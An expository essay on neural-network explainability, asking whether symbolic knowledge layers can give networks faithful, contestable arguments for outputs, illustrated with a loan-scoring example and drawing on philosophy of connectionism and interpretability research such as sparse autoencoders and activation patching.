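# Explainability of neural networks and whether knowledge layers can give them arguments for their outputs

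## Neural networks, knowledge layers and what counts as an argument

A neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many small connected calculations. It learns its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Explainability is the study of how people can understand why such a program gave the output it did. A recurring complaint in the field is that a network can produce an answer but cannot argue for it, because it stores what it has learned as numerical weights and not as statements. A common remedy is a knowledge layer, an explicit symbolic component (named concepts, logical rules, a store of facts, a proof checker) that engineers attach to the network to name, constrain, check or justify what it computes. Judging this remedy requires some understanding of how a network computes and a stricter definition of argument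 than the everyday one.

### One unit, then many

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a neural network as a large number of units joined in a pattern of connections. Input units take in the information, output units give the result, and hidden units lie between them. "Connectionist model" is an older name for the same thing. Each unit does very little. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function:

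$$y = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Suppose a bank uses a single unit to score loan applications. An applicant, Ana, earns 30,000 euros a year, owes 20,000 and missed three repayments in the past twelve months. With money measured in tens of thousands of euros, her inputs are 3, 2 and 3. If the weights are 0.8, −0.5 and −0.9 and the bias is 0.2, the sum is 2.4 − 1.0 − 2.7 + 0.2 = −1.1. The logistic curve, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts that to a score of about 0.25. The bank lends only to applicants who score above 0.5, so it turns Ana down.

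Nobody chooses those weights by hand. Training starts from arbitrary ones and compares the unit's output with recorded outcomes. A loss function measures the error, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step downhill:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

For this unit, with the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient is $(y - t)\,x_i$, where $t$ is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. Suppose the bank's records contain an earlier borrower with exactly Ana's figures who did repay. The error is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and with a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 the weight on missed repayments goes from −0.9 to −0.675. Once the other weights and the bias have changed too, the same figures score 0.65. Training repeats this over many examples. It records no reasons at any step, and the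 only trace it keeps of the earlier borrower's repayment is a small change in the weights and bias.

Back-propagation efficiently computes the gradient for weights deep inside a network with hidden units. Futia and Vetrò (2020), in *On the Integration of Knowledge Graphs into Deep Learning Models*, trace it to the connectionist research of the 1980s, along with distributed representation, in which many features together represent each input and each feature takes part in representing many inputs. Distributed representation makes a large network hard to read. In Ana's single unit, anyone can see that −0.9 counts missed repayments against her, but several layers into a deep network, a weight connects one unnamed pattern to another. Whether some of those patterns nonetheless stand for things people have words for is disputed. Futia and Vetrò also point out that training on the same data can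 yield several equally accurate networks with different internal paths, so a correct account of one may be wrong about another.

### Facts, rules and graphs

Older artificial intelligence used symbolic systems, which hold statements and derive new ones from them by rules. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in July 2026, cites MYCIN, an early medical expert system that could show which of its rules had led to a diagnosis. A symbolic loan system might hold the fact that Ana missed three repayments in a year, a rule that anyone who missed three or more in a year is high-risk, and a rule that the bank does not lend to high-risk applicants. It would reach its refusal in two steps, and Ana could read and dispute each of them. However, people usually have to write down the knowledge these systems use, and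 the systems deal poorly with noise and with raw material like photographs, which neural networks handle well.

Proposals for knowledge layers often use two kinds of symbolic resource, ontologies and knowledge graphs. An ontology is a formal statement of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations that can hold between them. A knowledge graph is a store of particular facts, in which named relations connect entities. A medical ontology might state that patients have conditions and that type 2 diabetes is a kind of diabetes. A knowledge graph could contain the path that Stan and colleagues use as a toy example: a patient *has condition* diabetes, which *increases risk* of a complication. Software can reason over the two together to flag an entry that assigns diabetes to a hospital ward, classify a patient with type 2 diabetes as having diabetes, and infer that this patient has a raised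 risk of the complication even though nobody entered that as a fact.

### Explanation, justification and argument

Ana asks why the bank refused her. Besold and Uckelman (2018) discuss nearly the same case in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. They write that the algorithm's "no" may well be a reason why the bank refused, but that the applicant learns about as much from it as a child who wants a second sweet learns from "because I said so".

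Ana could want an explanation, a justification or an argument. An explanation is an account of what caused the model to give its output. A justification is a reason to think the output is correct, whether or not that reason helped cause it. An argument has stated premises and a stated step from them to the conclusion, and it is open to objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a similar distinction for human conduct, between normative reasons, which favour or justify an act, and motivating reasons, which guide the person who acts. These can easily differ. In an earlier entry in the encyclopedia, a character called Galahad acts on false beliefs and crazy desires, so his reasons explain what he does without justifying it.

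Besold and Uckelman use "explanation" more loosely, for any reason that serves the person asking. The reason must be relevant to the purpose of the question, let the hearer act in a better-informed way, and be at least roughly true. In their example, someone asks why a car is red. A good answer in a physics lesson is that it reflects light of 625 to 740 nanometres, while a friend who knows the owner dislikes red is better served by hearing that the dealer had no other colour. They seem right that explanations should suit their audience, and accepting rough truth is sensible when a doctor simplifies for a patient. It is riskier when a bank explains a decision, since a reason can be roughly true of the applicant and still have nothing to do with the decision. Besold and Uckelman do not count after-the-fact rationalisations as adequate explanations.

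Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing an algorithm's inner workings than on understanding why its decision is correct, a property they call justifiability. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, likewise treat justifying a decision to its recipients as separate from explaining it. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on certifying machine-learning applications, argues instead that demanding convincing arguments is the wrong approach until some method ensures that they represent the real chain of causes. Its reason is that people's simple arguments for their own complex decisions are mostly after-the-fact justifications, and a machine's could be too.

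Each position suits someone with a different question. If Ana only wants to know whether she is a bad risk, a sound justification is enough, however the model reached its output. An inspector who suspects the bank of lowering scores for certain neighbourhoods needs to know what caused the output, and a sound justification would mislead the inspector.

*The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) sets out the scheme for analysing arguments that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. Toulmin thought the division into premises and conclusion was too coarse and distinguished six elements, most of which answer questions a challenger might ask. In his own example, Harry was born in Bermuda and is therefore presumably a British subject. Ana's case can be put in the same form.

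| Element | The challenger's question | Ana's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What are you asserting? | Ana is too risky to lend to. |
| Datum | What have you got to go on? | She missed three repayments in the past year. |
| Warrant | How do you get there? | Someone who missed three repayments in a year is generally too risky to lend to. |
| Qualifier | How strong is the step? | Presumably. |
| Backing | Why does the warrant hold? | Records show that most such borrowers defaulted. |
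| Rebuttal | When would it not hold? | Unless the payments failed through the bank's own error. |

The single unit's formula has only some of the parts listed in the table. The datum appears as an input, and the weight of −0.9 serves partly as a warrant because it makes the datum move the score towards refusal. Nothing in the formula corresponds to backing or rebuttal. It has no input for *why* a payment failed, so it cannot take into account the most natural objection Ana could make.

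Backing also differs from field to field. Verheij reports three of Toulmin's warrants that look alike but have different kinds of backing. A system of classification backs taking a whale to be a mammal, statutes back taking someone from Bermuda to be British, and statistics back taking someone from Saudi Arabia to be a Muslim. A network that has learned from past cases can offer statistical backing at best. If the bank's real ground for refusing someone is a legal age limit, no amount of repayment data will back it.

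People tend to mistake warrants for unstated premises. In *Toulmin's Warrants*, Hitchcock (2002) argues that a warrant is a general rule that licenses the step from premises to conclusion, and that several different rules may license the same step. Take the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule could cover anything no more dangerous than alcohol, anything no more dangerous than some other legal thing, or marijuana alone. Hitchcock considers it a mistake to ask which rule the argument *really* assumes, and asks instead whether any of them is well established. This is a good way to judge an argument, but finding a sound rule that leads from Ana's record to a refusal does not show that the network computed anything like it.

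### Attaching symbols to a network

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, sort systems by what they give their users. An *opaque* system does not show how it gets from input to output, either because its owner keeps this secret or because inspecting it would not help. An *interpretable* system lets a user with the right training study the mathematics of the mapping, for example by comparing the weights in a regression. Ana's single unit is interpretable, but they think a deep network is unlikely to be so for most users. A *comprehensible* system produces symbols, typically words or images, that help the user work out how the output relates to the input, though its inner workings may remain opaque. The same doctor can be comprehensible to a patient, by naming the signs in the test results that point to the diagnosis, and interpretable to a colleague,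 by outlining the technical steps from results to diagnosis.

Interpretable and comprehensible systems both leave the reasoning to the user. Doran and colleagues consider this dangerous because users with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently. They therefore propose a fourth notion, the *truly explainable* system, which does the reasoning itself. It adds a knowledge base and a reasoning engine to a comprehensible network. The knowledge base records how the concepts behind the emitted symbols relate to one another, and the engine combines the symbols with this knowledge. For example, a network might label a photograph "factory" and also emit "conveyor belt" and "worker". If the knowledge base contains the rule that a place where workers tend conveyor belts is a factory, the engine can deduce the label from the symbols and the rule, and this deduction serves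 as the explanation.

This is a position paper whose only data are word counts from conference proceedings, and Doran and colleagues did not build such an engine. The design also has a weakness, since nothing in it makes the network base its label on the words it emits. A network that recognised factories by their strip lighting could emit "conveyor belt" anyway, and the deduction would still work.

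Futia and Vetrò make perhaps the clearest case for knowledge graphs. They argue that most explanation techniques for deep learning serve people who can already handle the mathematics, that the approximations these techniques produce can mislead everyone else, and that symbols could be a common language. They name three research challenges. *Knowledge matching* means tying a network's inputs, hidden units or outputs to entities in a graph or classes in an ontology. *Cross-disciplinary explanations* draw on ontologies that biologists, lawyers or financiers have already built, so that a specialist can follow the explanation without knowing machine learning. *Interactive explanations* rely on querying the graph. Futia and Vetrò describe a system by Wang and colleagues in which a neural network extracts the contents of an image as graph facts, links them to the public knowledge graph DBpedia,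 and translates a user's question into a formal query over the result.

Futia and Vetrò call knowledge graphs explainable by nature. This is true of the graph, since one can follow every link, but it does not make the network explainable. That depends on how closely the network is matched to the graph. If the matching is loose, a clear path through the graph is another approximation of the kind they warn against.

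Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 and grouped them by the point at which symbols enter the system.

Extraction methods account for 79. They are post hoc, meaning that they are applied after training and leave the network $f$ unchanged. They approximate its predictions with a symbolic model, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. For the bank, one rule might be "IF missed repayments ≥ 3 THEN refuse". Some researchers instead extract argument graphs, in which considerations support and attack one another.

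Another 71 studies inject knowledge during training, most simply by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda L_{sym}(\theta; C)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $C$ for a set of symbolic conditions, and $L_{sym}$ for the degree to which the network violates them. The bank could penalise any network in which an extra missed repayment *raises* the score. A larger $\lambda$ enforces the conditions more strictly, but reduces accuracy where they are wrong or incomplete. Engineers can guarantee compliance only by building the conditions into the architecture, because a penalty merely discourages violations. Even then, as Stan and colleagues note, compliance with a rule does not reveal how the network works internally.

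The remaining 123 studies describe hybrids, which put symbolic reasoning into the computation itself. A network $g_\theta$ processes the input $x$, an operator $R$ reasons over the network's output, and the prediction is $R(g_\theta(x))$. Concept bottlenecks, which force the network to predict named concepts first, are one example. Hybrids have the best claim to giving reasons that contributed to the prediction, because the prediction is computed from the symbols, but a symbol may not represent the concept it is labeled with.

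Interest has shifted accordingly. Between 2020–2022 and 2023 to mid-2025, the number of extraction studies fell from 37 to 35, while injection studies rose from 18 to 42 and hybrid studies from 46 to 69. These figures only count publications, though, and Stan and colleagues found few studies with human subjects. They also caution that symbolic form alone does not make something comprehensible, because a list of rules can be too long for anyone to follow.

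### Four tests

A stated reason amounts to an argument for a network's output, in the full sense, if it passes four tests.

1. **The premises are in terms the recipient understands.** "You missed three repayments" passes for Ana. "Hidden unit 212 was active" does not.
2. **The premises support the conclusion by a stated step.** This is Toulmin's warrant. A bare list of the factors that mattered most has data and no warrant.
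3. **The premises are what produced the output.** The usual name for this is faithfulness, and it comes in degrees.
4. **Challenging a premise can change the output.** The usual name is contestability. Alfrink et al. define contestable systems as open and responsive to human intervention throughout their lifecycle, from design onwards. European data protection law, in Stan and colleagues' summary, requires organisations that make significant automated decisions to give meaningful information about the logic involved and to allow people to contest the result. For that, Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, hold that transparency about the system is too little; people need to see the rationale.

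A justification may pass tests 1 and 2 but fail test 3. Suppose the bank replaces its single unit with a deep network that has learned a pattern in postcodes, and adds a knowledge layer that prints "three missed repayments" on Ana's refusal. The words are plain, and the bank's records support the step. But the network would have refused her even with no missed repayments. Correcting the three to zero in her file shows this, because her score does not change. In the single unit with its original weights, the same correction raises her score from 0.25 to 0.83, and she gets the loan.

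Tests 3 and 4 can also give different results. For example, the single unit gives a score of 0.02 to an applicant who earns 10,000 euros, owes 40,000 and has missed three repayments. Removing the missed repayments raises the score to 0.27, so they affected it, but the bank still refuses. Conversely, a clerk at the bank may overturn a refusal because the applicant has disproved a premise that the network never used.

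## Whether a trained network has reasons it could cite

The weight of −0.9 in the bank's single unit has an obvious meaning because it multiplies an input that people had already named. A deep network recombines its inputs many times before it reaches an output, so the meaning of the numbers in between is much less obvious. Critics make three claims that are easy to confuse: that networks contain no concepts, that they contain concepts which are hard to find, and that they contain concepts but do not combine them into arguments.

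If the bank's new deep network contains no concepts, any reason in plain words that the bank gives Ana for refusing her is made up, however sensible it sounds. If the concepts are merely hard to find, engineers can look for them, and better tools will help. If the network has concepts but never combines them, the bank could truthfully list the factors that counted against her, but not a rule that led from those factors to the refusal, because the network used no such rule.

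### Concepts as patterns of activity

The case against concepts usually starts with Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which describes networks at two levels. The conceptual level uses the concepts people consciously use to think about a task, and the subconceptual level uses the activity of individual units. One of Smolensky's examples is a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that produces the past tense of English verbs. People would describe it as turning "go" into "went", but inside the network, "go" is a large pattern over fine-grained features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

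Smolensky expected this because of a trade-off between complex operations and complex meanings. A symbolic program can give each symbol the meaning of an ordinary word because it can apply complicated operations to the symbols. A network's units only do simple arithmetic, so he argued that the complexity must be in their meanings instead. The result is distributed representation, with each concept spread over many units.

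Suppose a layer in a toy version of the bank's network has two units, and three facts about an applicant affect them. Missed repayments push the two activations towards (1, 0), heavy debt pushes them towards (−0.5, 0.87), and a recent job loss pushes them towards (−0.5, −0.87). No single word describes what either unit means. If the first unit's activation is −0.5, the cause could be debt or a lost job, but the two activations together show which it was.

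Smolensky held that a complete, formal and precise account of what a network does is generally feasible only at the level of the units. He did not claim that networks lack concepts, but he thought accounts in terms of concepts were approximations. He compared the unit-level account to quantum mechanics and the conceptual one to classical mechanics. On this view, "the network refuses people who miss repayments" might hold for the great majority of applicants and fail for a few, and only the numbers would give an exact account.

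Smolensky made an exception for the conscious following of rules, which he thought concepts could describe quite precisely; intuition was harder to describe this way. He also listed why knowledge in the form of explicit rules is so useful to a society: many people have access to it, different people can check whether a conclusion follows, and beginners can apply it. An expert's intuition has none of these properties. Ana wants roughly these properties from the bank, so if its network works like an expert's intuition, a faithful account of its decision in words can only be approximate. Smolensky offered all this as hypotheses and expected that assessing them would take at least a decade.

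### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drew a more radical conclusion from the same picture. They began with how people explain one another, using an example in which Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one he used. He may have relied on his belief about the train without thinking of the hotel at all.

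They called the assumption behind this *propositional modularity*. It holds that beliefs are separate states with meanings, and that each can cause something while others have no effect. Many older models of memory fit this assumption. A semantic network, for example, stores each proposition as a node with labelled links, so one can delete a single proposition without changing the rest, or check whether a search reached it.

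To show that neural networks can be different, they trained a small one, Network A, on sixteen propositions. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs coded the subject and eight the predicate, so that "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They used back-propagation until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

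A network of this size has 73 weights and biases if every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer. Many of them contribute to every answer, and each helps to store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that "it simply makes no sense to ask" whether the stored version of one particular proposition caused an answer. They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Storing the extra proposition in a semantic network would mean adding one node. Networks A and B instead differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the belief that fish have eggs.

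Clouseau's case applies the third of the four tests, faithfulness, to a person. Even if the question of which belief he used has no answer for a network, as Ramsey and colleagues argue, an explanation can still be faithful about the network's input, because their argument concerns only what is stored in the weights. Ana's missed repayments are an input, or in Toulmin's terms a datum, and anyone can change them and watch the score, no matter how tangled the weights are. The argument threatens only explanations that cite the warrant, the stored generalisation that takes the network from the missed repayments to the refusal.

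Ramsey, Stich and Garon considered whether separate beliefs could be found in the activity of a network's hidden units. Each proposition produced its own pattern over the four hidden units of Network A. "Dogs have fur", for example, produced (21, 75, 73, 12). They objected that such a pattern exists only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas people go on believing for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A standing disposition to produce the pattern does last, but all of Network A's dispositions depend on the same weights, so they could see no sense in which one of them is active in an answer and another is not. They conceded that the discovery of a hidden encoding that kept the propositions separate would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to show that such an encoding was likely.

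### Can a scattered belief be a cause?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, found a gap in the argument by Ramsey and colleagues. They conclude that a representation causes nothing because no separate part of the network represents a proposition. That follows only if a cause has to be a separate part, which they never argued. Egan compares this to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists can say that the gene causes the disease even if the chemical structures that make it up form no natural unit in biochemistry. She also cites a small distributed network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation, although it is spread over the network.

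Later work on language models gave this reply some experimental support. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of methods for finding concepts in networks, describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues traced the storage of facts in GPT-2, an early language model, mainly to certain middle layers. They then altered weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. This edit is close to the operation that made no sense for Network A, but it does not quite meet the standard of Ramsey and colleagues, which also requires everything else the model has stored to stay the same.

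The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to identify which beliefs caused an action without having to locate them. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* describes and criticises this proposal. On Clark's account, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. If someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the belief that there was a crash counts as a cause because they would not have dialled without it. The belief that cats have fur does not, since they would have dialled anyway. Stich returns to the Clouseau example to criticise this test. Suppose the belief about the train caused Clouseau's conclusion. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the train belief was not a cause.

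This is a good objection to a test that considers only the final decision, but it is weaker where the output is a score. A factor that does not change the decision can still change the score, as the missed repayments did for the applicant who owed 40,000 euros. Stored beliefs are harder to test this way. One could retrain the network without the relevant examples, but as Networks A and B show, the new network might differ from the old one almost everywhere, so it would be difficult to attribute a changed answer to the one missing belief.

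Clark also replies more generally in *Dealing in Futures* that people use sentences to describe protein folding and cooking without supposing that proteins or soup contain sentences. In his view, saying that someone believes something describes what the whole person can do, and the inner machinery behind it may be scattered and varied. In *Beyond Eliminativism*, he makes the related argument that a good high-level description can group together physically quite different mechanisms. That would answer the complaint by Ramsey and colleagues that all the possible networks which store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a network theorist could describe.

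Clark's account may well be right about when a network as a whole counts as believing something, but it does little to help Ana find out what in her case led the bank's network to rate her a bad risk. To find that out, someone has to change the input or something inside the network and see whether the output changes.

Stich himself came to doubt the step from "common sense is wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". Theories are often badly wrong about things that exist, and he no longer thought there was a correct theory of reference that could settle whether a mistaken theory's terms still refer to something real.

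### Saba's prediction

Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, makes a much stronger claim in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a BLOG@CACM essay written when o1 was OpenAI's newest reasoning model. He argues that distributed networks contain no concepts, only "semantically meaningless" microfeatures, and that once a network has broken its inputs into these, nobody can explain the output in terms of the original parts.

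Saba illustrates the consequences with two imaginary robots computing 3 × (5 + 2). The first has explicit definitions of addition and multiplication, so it can compute any such expression and explain how it did so. The second has learned from examples, and Saba compares its memory to a fuzzy look-up table that returns the answer to the most similar expression it has seen. It cannot explain its answer, and it fails on expressions unlike those in its training data. He concludes that networks will never manage high-level reasoning, planning or deep language understanding, at any scale, because the limits come from the architecture. One limit he cites is that networks cannot reason with quantified variables, the "for every *x*" and "there is some *x*" of logic.

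John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence to whom Saba appeals, raised an earlier version of the worry about logic in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a draft reply to Smolensky. He noted that a network for classifying rooms took in only facts about one room at a time, such as whether it contained a stove, so it could not learn that the butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, still judged that the networks of their day could represent only fragments of first-order logic, the logic of relations and quantified variables. This matters for arguments because a warrant like "anyone who missed three repayments in a year is high-risk" is a quantified statement. Others thought the limit was less basic. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*,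 pointed to numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks. McCarthy himself thought it very likely that a system below the level of symbols could describe objects and their positions, and asked only whether the existing networks could.

Saba reported that the models available to him could not solve a sliding puzzle with eight tiles. They also misread a sentence about someone who visited Barcelona when it had beaten Real Madrid and was preparing a vote on independence. In that sentence, "Barcelona" refers to a place, a football team and a body of voters.

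Saba's claim about quantified variables already had a counterexample. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean, a formal language in which software can check proofs. One of the three was to find all real numbers that satisfy a condition for every positive integer, so its proof requires quantified variables. The result does not test Saba's claims about planning or the Barcelona sentence.

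A defender of Saba could reasonably answer that a system which submits its proofs to a checker is not a pure neural network, since the checker applies explicit logical rules and rejects bad steps. AlphaProof also relies on a search procedure. But a neural network proposes the steps, and Saba argued that no network could reason with quantified variables.

A network's ability to generalise to new problems does not show that it can explain itself. Saba's BLOG@CACM essay ties generalisation to understanding, and understanding to explanation. But when networks generalise, either they contain something like a model of addition or of logic, or generalisation does not require one. Researchers cannot tell which from correct answers alone, so they have to look inside the network.

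### Splitting activations into features

The simplest way to look for a concept is to train a *probe*, a small classifier for detecting the concept from the activations of one layer. If a probe can detect from the hidden units of the bank's network whether an applicant has lost a job, those units contain that information. Lee and colleagues repeat the standard warning that the network may not use what the probe detects, because the probe is trained separately. A probe also finds only the concepts that somebody thought to look for.

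A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for concepts without a list. It takes the activations $h$ of one layer of the original network, converts them into a longer list of numbers $f$, called features, and tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the following loss over a very large number of examples:

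$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few of them. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it.

The toy layer with two units shows why this can work. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions for missed repayments, heavy debt and job loss. An applicant whose only problem is heavy debt, at a strength of 2, produces the activations (−1, 1.74). Multiplying these by each direction gives about −1, 2 and −1. ReLU removes the negative numbers and leaves one active feature, heavy debt at 2. The autoencoder can therefore recover three separate concepts from two units, but only when few of them are present at once. With missed repayments and heavy debt both at a strength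 of 1, it finds the right two features but gives each only half its strength. If all three problems are equally strong, they cancel to (0, 0), the same activations as for an applicant with no problems.

A name for a feature is only a guess about what it stands for. To test what the feature *does*, researchers change its value and let the original network carry on from there:

$$h' = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

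Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $c$ is the new value. In Ana's case, an engineer could set the feature for missed repayments to zero. If her score rises, the feature had been lowering it.

In the best-known demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the inside of a network is semantically meaningless. Forcing a feature far above its usual range shows that it can drive the output, but showing that it did so in an ordinary case requires removing the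 feature in that case.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reported a less encouraging result for the tool. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, and only about 30% of the features in a large autoencoder were shared. Two inspectors who examined the bank's network this way could therefore produce rather different lists of factors, and neither list would be the network's own set of concepts.

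The features also turned out to be less useful than researchers had hoped. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary probes did better than classifiers built on autoencoder features when the requests differed from the training examples, and the team moved its effort elsewhere. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues likewise found that such classifiers had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes, even with scarce data or unreliable labels.

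These are failures of the autoencoder and don't show that the network lacks concepts. In the DeepMind experiment, the ordinary probe detected harmful intent very well from the same activations, so the information was present even though the autoencoder did not isolate it cleanly.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Finding concepts in a network does not show how the network uses them. Arithmetic is a good test case because everyone knows what a proper justification of 226 − 68 = 158 looks like. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models get such answers from memory or from a general procedure, like the written subtraction that children learn. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. The models had to complete short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without written steps.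 The researchers used 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations to find the relevant parts of a model and another 100 to check them, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

Their main technique is activation patching. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =", but replaced the activations of one component with those it had produced for a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, the right answer $r$ should become less likely and the other prompt's answer $r'$ more likely. They measured the effect as

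$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

where $P$ is the probability before the replacement and $P^*$ the probability after it. A replacement that halves the chance of 158 and doubles the chance of 38 has an effect of 1.

In Llama3-8B, a handful of components copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, and the layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer there. To check that they had found the right parts, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything else with its average activity over all the arithmetic prompts. They compared the strength of the correct answer in the reduced model, $NL(c)$, with its strength in the full model, $NL(M)$, and in a model with every component averaged out, $NL(\emptyset)$:

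$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

The selected parts scored 0.96, where 1 would mean that they account for all of the model's performance on these prompts. In the later layers, only about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were needed to get the answers right.

Most of these neurons followed patterns that a person can recognise. One responded to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range slightly more likely as answers. Others responded when one of the numbers in the problem fell in a certain range. The researchers listed such heuristics and wrote a program to compare each neuron with them. The program counted a match when the overlap between the inputs that activated the neuron and those the heuristic predicted met a threshold of 0.6. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation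 implemented at least one heuristic.

The heuristics produce the answer only in combination. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts those from 140 to 165, and a third boosts numbers that end in 8. 158 is the only number that all three boost. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the heuristics act together in no particular order. They found that it accounts for most of the models' accuracy and was already the main mechanism early in training.

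This is bad news for Saba's choice between a robot with definitions and a robot with a look-up table, because the models were doing neither. It also shows that a network can have reasons without having the reasons a teacher would accept. "The result lies between 150 and 180" is in plain terms, is true, and helped to produce the answer. Several facts of this kind can jointly single out 158, much as several clues can single out a suspect. But the step that would justify the answer to a pupil, borrowing a ten and subtracting the digits column by column, did not happen. A knowledge layer that printed it would give a perfect justification and a false explanation. (What a model writes when someone asks how it did a sum is a matter for the next section.)

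The study covers only four models, all from 2024 or earlier, which answered without writing out intermediate steps. In the Llama3-8B tests, all the numbers were between 0 and 1,000. The results therefore don't justify inferring that the models of 2026 prove theorems with a bag of heuristics. They do establish that correct answers are poor evidence that a network followed the rule that makes them correct.

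### From concepts to propositions

Even a full list of a system's active concepts would not show which proposition it represents or what attitude it has to that proposition. A proposition is a complete thought, made up of concepts, that can be true or false. The philosopher David Chalmers explains the problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Chalmers also notes that believing a certain group is often denied loans differs from having this as a goal. If an inspector found active features for "neighbourhood" and "refusal" in the bank's network, the network might be tracking a fact about past decisions, or it might be using the neighbourhood to lower Ana's score.

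Chalmers allows for loose counterparts of belief and desire that don't require a mind, and suggests that even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. He also separates attitudes active at a given moment, which would show up in a network's activations, from dormant ones, which its weights would hold. Ramsey and colleagues had objected that activations are too brief to be beliefs. Under this division, the weights could hold beliefs instead, though the problem of telling one dormant belief from another there remains.

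He proposes *thought logging* as a goal: a system that would record all of an AI's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. He regards it as a long-term project on which partial progress should be possible. Such a log would bring an inspector much closer to the premises of an argument, but it might not contain the argument itself, because a chronological list of beliefs does not record which beliefs led to which. The log would show that Clouseau had both the train and the hotel in mind, but not which one convinced him.

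In a few cases researchers have traced such a link. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers used a method related to sparse autoencoders that also tracks how features affect one another. Features for Texas became active on the way to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The intermediate conclusion that the state is Texas served as a premise for the next step, and changing it changed the output as an argument would require.

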